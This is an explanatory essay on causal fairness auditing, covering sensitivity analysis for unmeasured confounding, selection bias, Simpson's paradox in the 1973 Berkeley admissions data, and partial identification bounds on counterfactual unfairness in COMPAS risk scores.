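Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, developed a way to measure how much a hidden cause could matter. Their version of the law school model has race as the protected attribute and lets the GPA affect the LSAT score. Model A assumes that ε_G and ε_L are independent. Model B has the same equations, but its errors have a correlation p, which represents a hidden cause of both scores. The data do not determine p, so the auditor has to try different values:

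1. Fit Model A and calculate each student's residuals.
2. Train a predictor of first-year grades on the residuals. If Model A is true, this predictor is counterfactually fair.
3. Choose p, fit Model B, and use it to calculate the scores each student would have had with a different race.
4. Put those scores through Model A's equations to get new residuals, and predict the grade again.
5. Square the difference between each student's two predictions, and average over all students.

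With two errors, the worst case occurs when p is at its limit. With three or more, setting every correlation to the limit may be impossible. For example, if one error has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two others, those two cannot be uncorrelated. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore search over all the correlations together using gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that increases unfairness.

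They used this search on a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, to predict health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organization. Race was again the protected attribute.

In the law school data, unfairness rose noticeably as p went from 0 to 0.1, grew slowly until about 0.9, and then rose again. Negative correlations had less effect. The health service data gave a curve of the same shape. In both datasets, unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one with race as an input and one without. However, the scores for the ordinary predictors measure how far their predictions are from the fair predictor's, not how much they change with race, so the scores are not directly comparable.

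Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the initial jump and that numerical instability caused the final rise. The rest of the curve is also hard to attribute to confounding, as a linear version of the model shows:

G = αA + ε_G

L = βA + γG + ε_L

If the errors have correlation p and standard deviations σ_G and σ_L, let k = pσ_L/σ_G. A regression of L on A and G then gives γ + k instead of γ, and β − kα instead of β. The total effect of A on L is the direct part plus the part through G, which comes to

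(β − kα) + (γ + k)α = β + γα.

The two mistakes cancel in the total effect of A on L. For instance, if α = −0.5, β = 0, γ = 0.6 and k = 0.3, the regression gives a direct effect of 0.15 instead of 0 and an effect of G of 0.9 instead of 0.6, but the total is −0.30 either way. Model A's residual for L is ε_L − kε_G, which does not depend on A, so the predictor remains counterfactually fair for every value of p.

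By this calculation, the true curve for a linear model is flat at zero. The published curves probably rise because the fitted equations were imperfect, or because the fitting method penalized large coefficients, which kept the two mistakes from cancelling exactly. Correlated errors matter to an auditor who wants to separate direct effects from effects through the GPA. But a hidden cause can bias an estimate of the total effect only if it is associated with the protected attribute, and this analysis keeps the attribute independent of the errors.

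### How a hidden cause can produce a zero

Suppose an admissions office scores applications from 0 to 1 and marks women down by 0.06. Determination, which nobody records, adds 0.20 to an applicant's score. Among the applicants, 90% of the women and 60% of the men are determined.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Score without determination | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Score with determination | 0.70 | 0.64 |
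| Share who are determined | 60% | 90% |
| Average score | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Every woman loses 0.06, but the women's and men's averages are equal. Determination is 30 percentage points more common among the women, which raises their average by 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 and offsets the loss. An auditor who compares the averages would estimate an effect of zero, however large the sample.

In general,

estimate = true effect + impact × imbalance.

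*Impact* is the hidden cause's effect on the score, and *imbalance* is the difference in how common that cause is between the two groups. *Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (2026) divides confounding bias into the same two parts. If the audit adjusts for recorded features, only the imbalance that remains after adjustment matters.

Most sensitivity analyses start from an estimated effect and ask how strong an unobserved confounder would have to be to explain it away, as *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) explains. That question is useless when the estimate is already zero. The auditor should instead ask how strong confounding would have to be to hide a disparity as large as the tolerance δ. With an estimate of exactly zero, impact times imbalance must equal δ. For δ = 0.06:

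| Impact of the hidden cause on the score | Imbalance needed to hide 0.06 |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | 100 points |
| 0.10 | 60 points |
| 0.20 | 30 points |
| 0.40 | 15 points |

Sampling error reduces the amount of confounding needed to mask an effect. If the estimate is zero with a margin of error of 0.02, the data are consistent with an effect of −0.02, so confounding has to account for only the other 0.04 of an effect of −0.06. If the unmeasured cause has an impact of 0.20 on the outcome, an imbalance of 20 percentage points between the groups would be enough.

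A hidden cause can mask a disadvantage only if it favours the disadvantaged group. If every plausible hidden cause worked against women, an estimate of zero would therefore be evidence that the office did not mark them down.

Many hidden causes are not simply present or absent, so the ADHD study measures their strength as a share of variance. Its robustness value is the share of the remaining variance in both the treatment and the outcome that a confounder would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero. For a null result, the auditor can use the same method with δ as the target. In linear regression, the largest possible bias is

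s√d × √(R_Y² R_A² / (1 − R_A²)),

where s is the standard error, d is the degrees of freedom (roughly the number of people), and R_Y² and R_A² are the shares of remaining variance in the outcome and the attribute that the confounder explains. With 10,000 people and a standard error of 0.01, a confounder that explains 5.8% of each could hide a disparity of 0.06. With a million people, the standard error would fall to about 0.001, but s√d would stay the same and so would the 5.8%.

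A published audit can report this kind of result across a range of confounding strengths. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes a model that was ruled non-compliant, with the lower end of the confidence interval above the compliance threshold of 0.05 at every strength tried. To support a null result, an auditor would need the whole interval to stay between −δ and +δ at every plausible strength.

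Small effects are especially fragile because the bias does not shrink along with the effect:

| Confounding bias | Estimate if the true effect is −0.06 | Estimate if the true effect is −0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.03 | −0.03 | −0.27 |
| +0.06 | 0 | −0.24 |
| +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.21 |

A bias of 0.09 reverses the sign of the smaller effect but reduces the larger one by only 30%. This is a good reason to be cautious when an attribute is weakly associated with the outcome and the estimated effect is correspondingly small. A modest bias could also make a fair model appear to discriminate.

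Adjusting for more recorded features does not always help. Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, study cases where recorded variables stand in for a confounder that cannot be measured directly. If these proxies predict the exposure well, adjusting for them leaves little variation in the exposure, so any remaining confounding has a larger effect on the estimate. In data on smoking and lung cancer, they found that estimates became more sensitive to unmeasured confounding over time as smoking became more closely tied to socioeconomic status. A fairness audit could have the same problem if it adjusted for neighbourhood, school and income, which together may predict race closely.

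Some audits use the term "sensitivity analysis" for a weaker check. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* repeats its analysis with one recorded adjustment variable at a time. The differences by sex, age and socioeconomic status stayed within its tolerance of 5 percentage points. This is reassuring about the choice of recorded variables, but it does not test for the effect of unrecorded ones.

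### Selection into the dataset

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) show in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* that sex can be confounded in a dataset. They accept that treating sex as unconfounded is a good approximation for a whole population, because chance determines it at birth.

In the admissions office example, suppose half of all men and half of all women are determined, so sex and determination are unrelated in the population. Determined men and women apply at the same rate, 36%. Among the others, 24% of men apply but only 4% of women, because women are discouraged from a career in law. Selection alone therefore makes determined people 60% of male applicants (36 of every 60) and 90% of female applicants (36 of every 40), which is the imbalance that hid the disparity.

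The law school models assume that this does not happen. They imply that if the men in the data had been born female, their scores would have had the same distribution as those of the women in the data. Fawkes and colleagues point out that this would be implausible for the 1950s, when most men at college would probably not have gone had they been born female. They give the similar example of someone with a disability who can study for only half as many hours as other people but still earns the grades to apply. This applicant is probably exceptional, but the models would imply that without the disability they would have been average.

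They prove that ignorability survives selection only if changing people's sex would multiply everyone's chance of being in the data by the same factor. In the example, being born female would leave a determined man's chance at 36% but cut another man's from 24% to 4%. They list three ways to justify the assumption:

- The data cover the whole population.
- Selection does not depend on both the attribute and the other features in a way that links them, as in a random sample.
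- The effects of selection happen to balance exactly.

The law school data meet neither of the first two conditions, and there is no obvious reason to expect the exact balance that the third requires.

The proof also yields a test of models with independent errors. If women are in the data at a fraction r of the men's rate, such a model requires every woman's chance of selection to be r times what it would have been had she been male. No probability can exceed 1, so no woman's chance can exceed r. In Adult, a standard dataset on incomes from the US census, r is about 0.475. But the dataset included everyone in the census who met fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours, so women who met the rules had a selection probability of 1. No model with independent errors can therefore give the correct counterfactuals for sex in Adult.

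For the law school data, the calculation in the paper's appendix gives an r of 0.789, although the main table gives 0.753. Probably no identifiable kind of woman had such a high chance of being in the data, so the test is of little use there. Fawkes and colleagues stress that failing to reject the assumption is not good evidence for it. They also left race out of the analysis because a child's race is associated with family income, education and neighbourhood from birth, so ignorability would be doubtful even in a full census.

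If ignorability fails, a predictor built to be counterfactually fair under these models still satisfies demographic parity in the dataset, but Fawkes and colleagues argue that it has no causal guarantee beyond that. The near-zero estimate for sex would then show little more than that men and women who reached law school had similar scores.

An auditor can avoid part of the problem by asking a narrower question. In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) consider prosecutors who decide whether to charge people the police have arrested. They ask what the prosecutor would have decided if the arrest report had described the person's race differently, rather than what would have happened if the person had been born into another race. The arrest comes before this hypothetical change, so an auditor can estimate the effect of the described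 race on the charging decision even if the police discriminated.

They still need a form of ignorability among the people arrested. That assumption would fail if prosecutors read witness statements that the researcher did not have, and those statements were available more often for one race. The narrower question also leaves out any discrimination before the arrest. In the admissions example, an auditor who asked the narrower question and could measure determination would find the 0.06 penalty, but would not count the women who never applied.

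Selection can distort fairness estimates even when few people are missing. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examined 14 standard fairness datasets and judged that 85% had selection bias. For a model trained to satisfy equalized odds on Adult, they also calculated the largest violation that biased data could conceal. With at most 5% of the population missing and 5% of outcomes wrongly recorded, the violation could reach the maximum possible value. This is a worst case, and further assumptions about who is missing would narrow the range. Demographic parity was more robust than measures that depend on the outcome.

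### Training a model for the worst case

*Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) allows hidden causes to be linked to the protected attribute. The paper divides the attribute's association with the prediction into a direct effect, an indirect effect through mediators, and a spurious effect through common causes. Hidden confounding leaves these effects unidentified, so the method calculates upper and lower bounds for each.

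The width of the bounds depends on a parameter Γ. For an attribute with two values, Γ limits how much knowing the hidden cause could change the odds that a person belongs to one group rather than the other. At Γ = 1 there is no confounding, and at Γ = 2 the odds could at most double or halve. A neural network learns to predict the outcome while keeping the bounds on all three effects close to zero. If Γ is large enough, the true effects lie within the bounds.

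Schröder and colleagues tested the method on artificial datasets of 20,000 people each. The table shows the average bounds for one dataset with a hidden cause of both the attribute and the outcome. AUROC measures how well the model ranks people, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training method | Direct effect | Indirect effect | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | 0.82 |
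| Fair if nothing is hidden | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.79 |
| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.76 |

The worst-case method brought the effects closest to zero, with a modest loss of accuracy. In the next dataset, which had a higher confounding level, its AUROC was 0.52, compared with 0.80 for the model without constraints. A model that gives everyone the same prediction has no direct, indirect or spurious effect, so a near-zero result from a model this weak is unimpressive.

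The artificial data may also contain less confounding than the labels suggest. According to the paper's supplement, the hidden cause is normally distributed with a mean equal to the "confounding level", from 1 to 4, and a variance of e⁻⁴, or about 0.02. Raising the level therefore shifts the hidden cause by the same amount for everyone, but it still barely differs between people, so it cannot create much of an association between their group and their outcomes. If the supplement is accurate, the experiments provide little evidence about strong confounding.

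Another experiment used the method, with Γ = 2, to predict sentence lengths for drug offenders in a US survey of prisoners. Race was the protected attribute, previous convictions were the mediator, and family criminal history and citizenship were treated as unobserved. The ordinary model tended to predict much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the worst-case model predicted similar lengths for white and non-white offenders. The true causal effects in these data are unknown, so we cannot confirm from the similar predictions that the method removed the unfairness.

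### Choosing the strength of confounding

All these methods need a limit on the strength of confounding, and the data cannot provide one. Kilbertus and colleagues leave experts to decide which correlations are plausible. Schröder and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the field, for example by assuming the hidden cause is no stronger than some multiple of a recorded one. The ADHD study similarly compares its robustness values with the strongest recorded confounders.

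Such comparisons make the judgement easier to discuss. If the strongest recorded cause explained 2% of the variance in both group membership and the score, a hidden cause would have to be almost three times as strong to reach the 5.8% in the earlier example. But organizations often record what is easy to collect, so the most important cause may be unrecorded.

A single number may also be too simple. *Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies* (2026) notes that different outcomes can have different hidden causes, and that one hidden cause can affect them to different degrees. It concludes that the usual single-parameter analyses may misjudge how sensitive a result is. An audit of both test scores and grades, for instance, might need a separate limit for each.

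Other assumptions can make the result look more certain than it is. In an analysis of criminal defendants' data, *The Fragility of Fairness* removed one arrow from the causal diagram, so that recording errors no longer depended directly on a person's other features. The range for the false negative rate then shrank to a single value. The paper recommends starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others one at a time to show which ones produce a reassuring answer.

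The choice of Γ can determine whether an auditor rules out a disparity. For a hidden cause that is either present or absent, Γ allows an imbalance between two groups of at most (Γ − 1)/(Γ + 1). If two auditors ignore sampling error, they might both estimate an effect of zero at the admissions office and agree that no hidden cause has an effect larger than 0.20, yet reach different conclusions. One chooses Γ = 1.5, which allows an imbalance of 20 percentage points and a hidden disparity of up to 0.04, and concludes that a disparity of 0.06 is impossible. The other chooses Γ = 2, which allows 33 points and a disparity of up to 0.067, and cannot rule it out. In the example, 40% of the men but only 10% of the women lack determination, so the true Γ is 4 and the first auditor is wrong.

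## Berkeley graduate admissions and disparities that vanish after adjustment

Men and women in the law school data had similar scores to begin with. The 1973 graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, began with a clear gap: the university admitted about 44% of 8,442 men and 35% of 4,321 women. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell examined the decisions department by department in 1975. They found little difference between men and women within departments and concluded that the admissions committees showed no pattern of discrimination. (Many retellings add a lawsuit against the university, but according to *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) there was no such case.)

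### The gap in each department

*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications.

| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
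| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| Total | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Men's overall admission rate was about 14 percentage points higher than women's, but in no department was it more than 4 points higher. Departments A and B admitted most of their applicants, while the others rejected most of theirs. More than half of the men applied to A or B, but only 7% of the women did. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox.

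Freedman and colleagues adjust for department by weighting each department's admission rates by its total number of applicants, which gives 39% for men and 43% for women. Nearly all of that 4-point difference comes from Department A. Across the other five departments, the weighted gap is less than a tenth of a point, although the individual gaps are imprecise. In Department E, the women's rate was 4 points lower than the men's, with a 95% margin of error of nearly 8 points.

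### What the adjusted gap estimates

The adjusted gap concerns how the committees treated their applicants. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* quotes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which all the women keep their choice of department and change only the sex on their application forms. If admission depends only on sex and department, the six departments would have admitted these women at the men's rates. About 30% of them would have got in, which is within one or two people of the number actually admitted. In the reverse experiment, where men keep their departments but get the women's rates, the men's overall rate rises from 45% to 52%, because so many men applied to Department A, which admitted women at a higher rate.

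The adjusted gap in favour of women is therefore about 0, 4 or 7 points, depending on whether the weights come from the women's choices, everyone's or the men's. Plečko and Bareinboim recommend averaging the two directions of change, which here gives roughly 3.5 points. An auditor who reports only that the gap is "near zero after adjustment" leaves out the choice of weights, which affects the result.

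They also show how the adjusted gap fits into the overall one. Let A be 0 for women and 1 for men, let W stand for the mediators (here, department), and let Y(1, W(0)) be the result a person would get as a man if the mediators kept the values they would have had as a woman. With the signs arranged so that the parts add up, the gap between men and women is the sum of

direct = P(Y(1, W(0)) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 0)

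indirect = P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y(1, W(0)) = 1 | A = 0)

spurious = P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 0).

The decomposition changes the women's admission rate into the men's in three steps. The first step has the decision-maker see the women as men, and the resulting change in the rate is the direct part. The second also gives them the mediators they would have had as men, which adds the indirect part. The third replaces them with the actual men, who may differ for reasons that sex did not cause, and this adds the spurious part. For the six departments, the women's rate stays at about 30% in the first step and rises to about 45% in the second. The third step adds nothing, assuming that nothing confounds sex. The direct part is therefore close to zero, and the indirect part accounts for the whole 14-point gap.

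The overall gap alone could not have revealed this. Plečko and Bareinboim construct two admissions systems that both produce a 14-point gap. In one, the committees ignore sex, and men apply more often to departments with high admission rates. In the other, department makes no difference and the committees give men a 14-point bonus. Comparing men and women within departments distinguishes the two systems, which is a major advantage of adjustment.

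The two kinds of counterfactual fairness also lead to different conclusions here. Under the main definition of Kusner and colleagues, changing a person's sex can also change the department they apply to, so the overall gap makes the admissions unfair if nothing confounds sex. Their appendix has a path-dependent version that keeps the department as it was, so the gap through department choice does not count against the university.

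A direct effect close to zero in past decisions may not stay small in a model trained on them. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives the example of a company that has hired 49% of women and 51% of men. If a model predicts these rates perfectly and the company then hires everyone whose predicted chance is at least one half, it hires every man and no women.

### Department choice as a mediator

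Adjusting for department removes from the admissions gap the effect of anything that led men and women to apply to different departments. If a department had written to women to discourage them from applying, but judged those who applied anyway by the same standard as men, the adjusted gap would be zero. The glaucoma audit may have removed a disparity in the same way by holding patients' recorded characteristics fixed.

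Bickel and his colleagues did not think the situation was fair. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) quotes their conclusion that women are "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards fields that are more crowded and less well funded, with poorer job prospects. The paper argues that even if the committees were unbiased, one can still judge the outcome unfair because of what shaped women's choices of field.

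The indirect effect of sex on admission depends on departments' admission rates as well as applicants' choices. In Plečko and Bareinboim's simplified model of Berkeley, men are 20 percentage points more likely than women to apply to science departments, and the admission rate in those departments is 70 points higher. The indirect effect is the product, 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. It would vanish if women applied to science as often as men, or if the other departments had as many places per applicant. A university has some control over the number of places, so "women chose competitive departments" is an incomplete explanation of the gap.

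There is still a good case for the adjusted figure. Each department's committee saw only its own applicants and could admit only them. With the same applications and places, Berkeley could have equalized the overall admission rates only if some departments had favoured women over men. That would have been direct discrimination to correct a gap the committees had not caused. *Fair Enough?* (2023) gives this standard reading, in which the whole disparity follows from the applicants' choice of department.

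American disparate impact law allows for such reasoning, since a practice that disadvantages one group may be lawful if it serves a "business necessity". In Plečko and Bareinboim's method, the auditor lists the variables that count as necessary, and disparities that pass through them do not count as discrimination. European law also raises the question of which comparison to make. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) notes that the Berkeley admissions do not meet a legal test called negative dominance, because far fewer women than men applied and women made up only about 38% of the rejected applicants. The paper's preferred measure, demographic disparity, does detect an imbalance, because women made up a larger share of the rejected than of the admitted (about 29%). The conditional form of that measure makes the same comparison within each department, but someone still has to decide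 whether it is proper to condition on department.

I think department choice is a legitimate ground for different treatment when judging the admissions committees. If so, the adjusted gap is the right figure for judging them, and the overall gap is misleading. But department choice may not be a legitimate ground when judging the university, which allots the places, or the schools that advised the applicants. An audit of either should include disparities that arise through department choice.

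### Effects that cancel

An adjusted gap of zero can hide discrimination even in the committees' own decisions. Suppose two departments receive equal numbers of applicants, and being a woman raises the chance of admission by 0.10 in one and lowers it by 0.10 in the other. The average direct effect is zero even though both departments discriminate.

Something similar happens in the Berkeley figures when each department is weighted by the number of women who applied to it. Compared with what the men's admission rates would have produced, about 22 more women were admitted to Department A and about 12 more to B, D and F together, while about 32 fewer were admitted to C and E. These differences offset each other, so the total is close to zero. Chance could explain the smaller ones, but the gap in Department A is more than four standard errors from zero.

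An auditor can fix this by looking at the groups separately, but only if they know which groups to look at. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a startup where younger women are 20 percentage points less likely to be hired than younger men, while older men are 20 points less likely to be hired than older women. The average direct effect over all applicants is zero. The average over female applicants alone, who are more often young, is between 3 and 4 points against women. Within each age group, the effect is the full 20 points.

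The direct, indirect and spurious parts of a disparity can also cancel one another. In another of their examples, a firm hires accountants by a test on which women outperform men of the same age and older people outperform younger ones, but the female applicants are younger than the men. The indirect and spurious parts, which they put at 14 points each, cancel. The version below adds direct discrimination.

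| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a job if younger | 40% | 30% |
| Chance of a job if older | 80% | 70% |
| Share who are older | 25% | 50% |
| Overall chance | 50% | 50% |

At any age, men's lower test scores lower their rate by 20 percentage points, and the firm's favorable treatment of men raises it by 10. The women's rate is 50%. If the firm treated them as men, it would rise to 60%, so the direct part is +10. If they also had the test scores they would have had as men, it would fall to 40%, so the indirect part is −20. The actual men are older, which brings the rate back to 50%, so the spurious part is +10 and the three parts sum to zero.

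An auditor could correctly calculate three different gender gaps for this firm. The unadjusted gap is zero. Adjusting for age gives women a 10-point advantage. Adjusting for both age and test score gives men a 10-point advantage, and only this last estimate isolates the firm's bias.

### A hidden cause of department choice and admission

A comparison within departments reveals how the committees treated men and women only if no unrecorded cause affects both where people apply and whether they get in. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection with Bickel in the 1970s, using an applicant's state of residence as the hidden cause. Technical skill is another possible hidden cause. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) suggests that women who applied to engineering in 1973 may have been better qualified than the men who applied, so equal admission rates might be a sign of discrimination.

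Suppose there are 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group are strong candidates. An engineering department attracts 60% of the men, whether strong or not. It attracts 30% of the strong women and 10% of the others, because only confident women apply. The committee lowers every woman's chance of admission by 10 percentage points.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants | 300 | 150 |
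| Strong applicants admitted | 210 (70%) | 90 (60%) |
| Other applicants | 300 | 50 |
| Other applicants admitted | 90 (30%) | 10 (20%) |
| All admitted | 300 of 600 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

The department's gap is zero. Strong applicants are equally common among men and women in the whole pool, so nothing confounds sex. Restricting the comparison to one department creates the imbalance in strength, much as selection into law school could.

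Only 6% of the women in the table applied to Department A, so those who did may have been exceptionally strong applicants. If they were, their 20-point advantage in admission rate may overstate how well the committee treated them, or even conceal a penalty. The published counts do not include applicants' qualifications, so they cannot be used to check this.

### Testing for a direct effect when a cause is hidden

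*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* examines whether the figures could rule out fair committees even if a hidden cause influences both the choice of department D and admission. Under the hypothesis of fairness, sex has no direct effect on admission. The hypothesis allows sex to influence the choice of department but assumes that nothing confounds the effects of sex.

Without a hidden cause, the hypothesis would imply equal admission rates for men and women in every department. With one, it implies something much weaker. If sex has no direct effect, department d would give each applicant the same result as a man or as a woman. Let q be the share of people whom d would admit if they applied. Since nothing confounds sex, q is the same for both sexes. The women who applied to d and got in are at most a share q of all women, and the men who applied and were rejected are at most 1 − q of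 all men. Therefore

P(D = d, Y = 1 | A = 0) + P(D = d, Y = 0 | A = 1) ≤ 1,

and likewise with admission and rejection swapped. Pearl derived inequalities of this kind in 1995 for testing instruments, and sex plays the part of the instrument here because the hypothesis lets it affect admission only through department.

If the true probabilities violate an inequality and the other assumptions hold, there is a direct effect. The paper proves that whenever the inequalities hold, some causal model without a direct effect fits the data perfectly. It also shows that the test is the same whether one states the hypothesis of no direct effect in terms of the causal diagram, individual counterfactuals or average effects in each department.

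The data for the six departments easily satisfy the inequalities. None of a million sets of probabilities, drawn with a Bayesian model from the range the data support, violated them. The paper concludes that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from these records.

The test could not have produced any other result. Neither sum can exceed the share of women who applied to the department plus the share of men who did. The largest such total is 44%, in Department C, where 32% of the women and 12% of the men applied. Even if all six departments had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the figures would have satisfied the inequalities. Explaining that outcome without a direct effect would require every applicant to have chosen a department that would admit them if they were male and one that would reject them if they were female. The assumptions allow this explanation, though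 no reasonable person would believe it.

The paper gives a formula that bounds the direct effect of being a woman on the chance of admission in each department. As expected, the bounds are wide. Even in Department C, where they are narrowest, the effect could be anywhere from −81 to +74 percentage points. Assuming a limit on the strength of the hidden cause, as was done for the law school data, would narrow this range.

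The paper also applied the test to 5,239 doctoral students at a large Dutch university, which awarded *cum laude* to 6.57% of the men and 3.68% of the women between 2011 and 2021. This gap persists within academic fields, so an auditor who assumed no hidden cause would conclude that the awards were unfair. An auditor who allowed for a hidden cause would get the result "undecidable", as for Berkeley, even though the gap there disappeared.

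## Bounds on counterfactual unfairness in COMPAS recidivism scores

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with new offences over the following two years. Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had scored 5 or more, which ProPublica counted as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had scored below 5. A higher-risk score still meant much the same for both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received one reoffended. Reoffending was more common among the Black defendants (51% against 39%), and an imperfect score cannot equalize all these measures when the underlying rates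 differ. Both comparisons are correct, and the dispute is about which disparity matters. None of these figures measures what a defendant's score would have been had their race been different.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) examines that causal question using the same records. It reports intervals because the records are compatible with many values.

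### Bounding one person's counterfactual

The approach comes from *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2019). Suppose a hypothetical white defendant with few prior convictions has a 20% chance of a high score. For Black defendants, the chance is 25% with few convictions and 60% with many. Had this defendant been Black, the police might have arrested him more often, but nobody can observe the record he would have had. His chance of a high score would have been between 25% and 60%, so being Black would have raised it by 5 to 40 percentage points.

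Wu, Zhang and Wu assumed a known causal diagram with no hidden common causes, so the counterfactual is unidentified only if the profile describing the person includes a mediator. They compute bounds by replacing the mediator's unknown value with the values that make the prediction highest and lowest. If the whole interval between the bounds lies within the tolerance, the model is fair for that profile, and if the whole interval lies outside, it is unfair. Otherwise, it is not possible to tell from the data whether the model is fair for that profile.

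They checked the bounds on 100,000 simulated people, for whom they knew the true effects:

| Profile | Bounds on the effect | True effect | Verdict at a tolerance of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 to 0.399 | 0.328 | Unfair |
| 2 | 0.177 to 0.471 | 0.467 | Unfair |
| 3 | −0.082 to 0.147 | −0.038 | Undetermined |
| 4 | 0.145 to 0.374 | 0.145 | Unfair |

The true effect is almost at the top of the interval for profile 2 and at the bottom for profile 4, so the midpoint is not a best guess. The third interval is also inconclusive, although the true effect is within the tolerance.

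Even wide bounds can contradict an estimate of zero. On the Adult income data, Wu, Zhang and Wu trained a classifier on residuals from an additive model, the method Kusner and colleagues had used to make law school predictions fair. For one profile, the bounds put the effect of sex between 0.17 and 0.87. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) later covered most earlier causal fairness measures with a single definition.

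### The COMPAS measures and causal diagram

Rho and colleagues allow hidden common causes and bound effects on both groups and individual profiles. They reduce every variable to two values. The outcome Y is 1 for a score above 5, and the protected attributes are race (African-American or other), age (over or under 30) and sex. The possible mediators W are the severity of the charge and whether the defendant had more than two prior offences.

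Their main measures are the direct, indirect and spurious parts of a gap, as for Berkeley, but here the direct and indirect parts are for people with A = 1, and the spurious part compares the groups with A set to 0. The results below reverse the sign of their direct effect so that the three parts add up to the gap.

Rho and colleagues found the causal diagram using Fast Causal Inference, an algorithm that searches for diagrams that fit the pattern of independences in the data. Such a search usually leaves some arrows undetermined. They settled these with background knowledge, for example that a criminal record cannot affect someone's age, and allowed hidden common causes wherever the search permitted them. This produced one diagram for each attribute.

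In these diagrams, age can affect the score directly and through the mediators, while sex can affect it only through the mediators. Race has no causal path to the score. Hidden common causes, such as the neighbourhood where a person lives, account for the whole association between race and the score.

### From court records to an interval

Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, proved that a finite number of hidden types is enough when the observed variables have finitely many values. This makes a search possible even though a hidden cause could in principle take infinitely many forms. If the only variables were race and whether the score was high, for instance, there would be four types of defendant: those who score high whatever their race, those who never do, those who do only if Black, and those who do only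 if not Black. Rho and colleagues extended the result to direct and indirect effects. Their race analysis has four two-valued variables and so 16 possible records, for which 17 types for each hidden cause are sufficient, and they used 20.

Their algorithm then builds many complete causal models that fit the records:

1. Start with random rules for how each variable responds to its causes, and make all hidden types equally likely.
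2. Assign each defendant a hidden type that could have produced their record, favouring the types that are currently more probable.
3. Draw new response rules that agree with the records and the assigned types.
4. Count the defendants of each type, add a small constant to each count, and use the totals to draw new type probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to 1).
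5. Calculate the direct, indirect and spurious parts, which is possible because the model now specifies everything.

Rho and colleagues repeated steps 2 to 5 for 2,000 rounds to let the process settle, then kept the results of the next 4,000. The reported interval covers the middle 95% of those results.

If the assumptions and data determine the answer, the sampled models converge on it. Zhang and colleagues showed this for an identified probability, where the samples converged to the true value of 0.5085. They also tested an unidentified quantity, the share of people who would have an outcome with a treatment but not without it. Its true value was 0.1867, and the samples gave an interval from 0 to 0.6775, which matched the best possible bounds.

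### The intervals for race, age and sex

| Attribute | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (African-American compared with others) | 0 by assumption | 0 by assumption | 0.235 to 0.277 | 0.254 |
| Age (over 30 compared with under 30) | −0.451 to −0.033 | −0.111 to −0.035 | −0.261 to 0.316 | −0.202 |
| Sex (men compared with women) | 0 by assumption | −0.020 to 0.166 | −0.128 to 0.152 | 0.063 |

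Three of the estimated intervals contain zero: the spurious part for age and both estimated parts for sex. They are 58, 19 and 28 percentage points wide, so they do not show that these effects are small.

Rho and colleagues get zero for the direct and indirect effects of race because the diagram they chose has no causal path from race to the score. With that diagram, no data could have changed the result. They conclude that COMPAS satisfies Kusner and colleagues' criterion for race, but this depends on leaving out every such path, which is questionable. In their own introductory example, racially biased judges give some defendants longer criminal records, which would be an indirect path. ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score after adjustment for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and sex. A hidden common cause could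 explain that association, but so could an effect of race.

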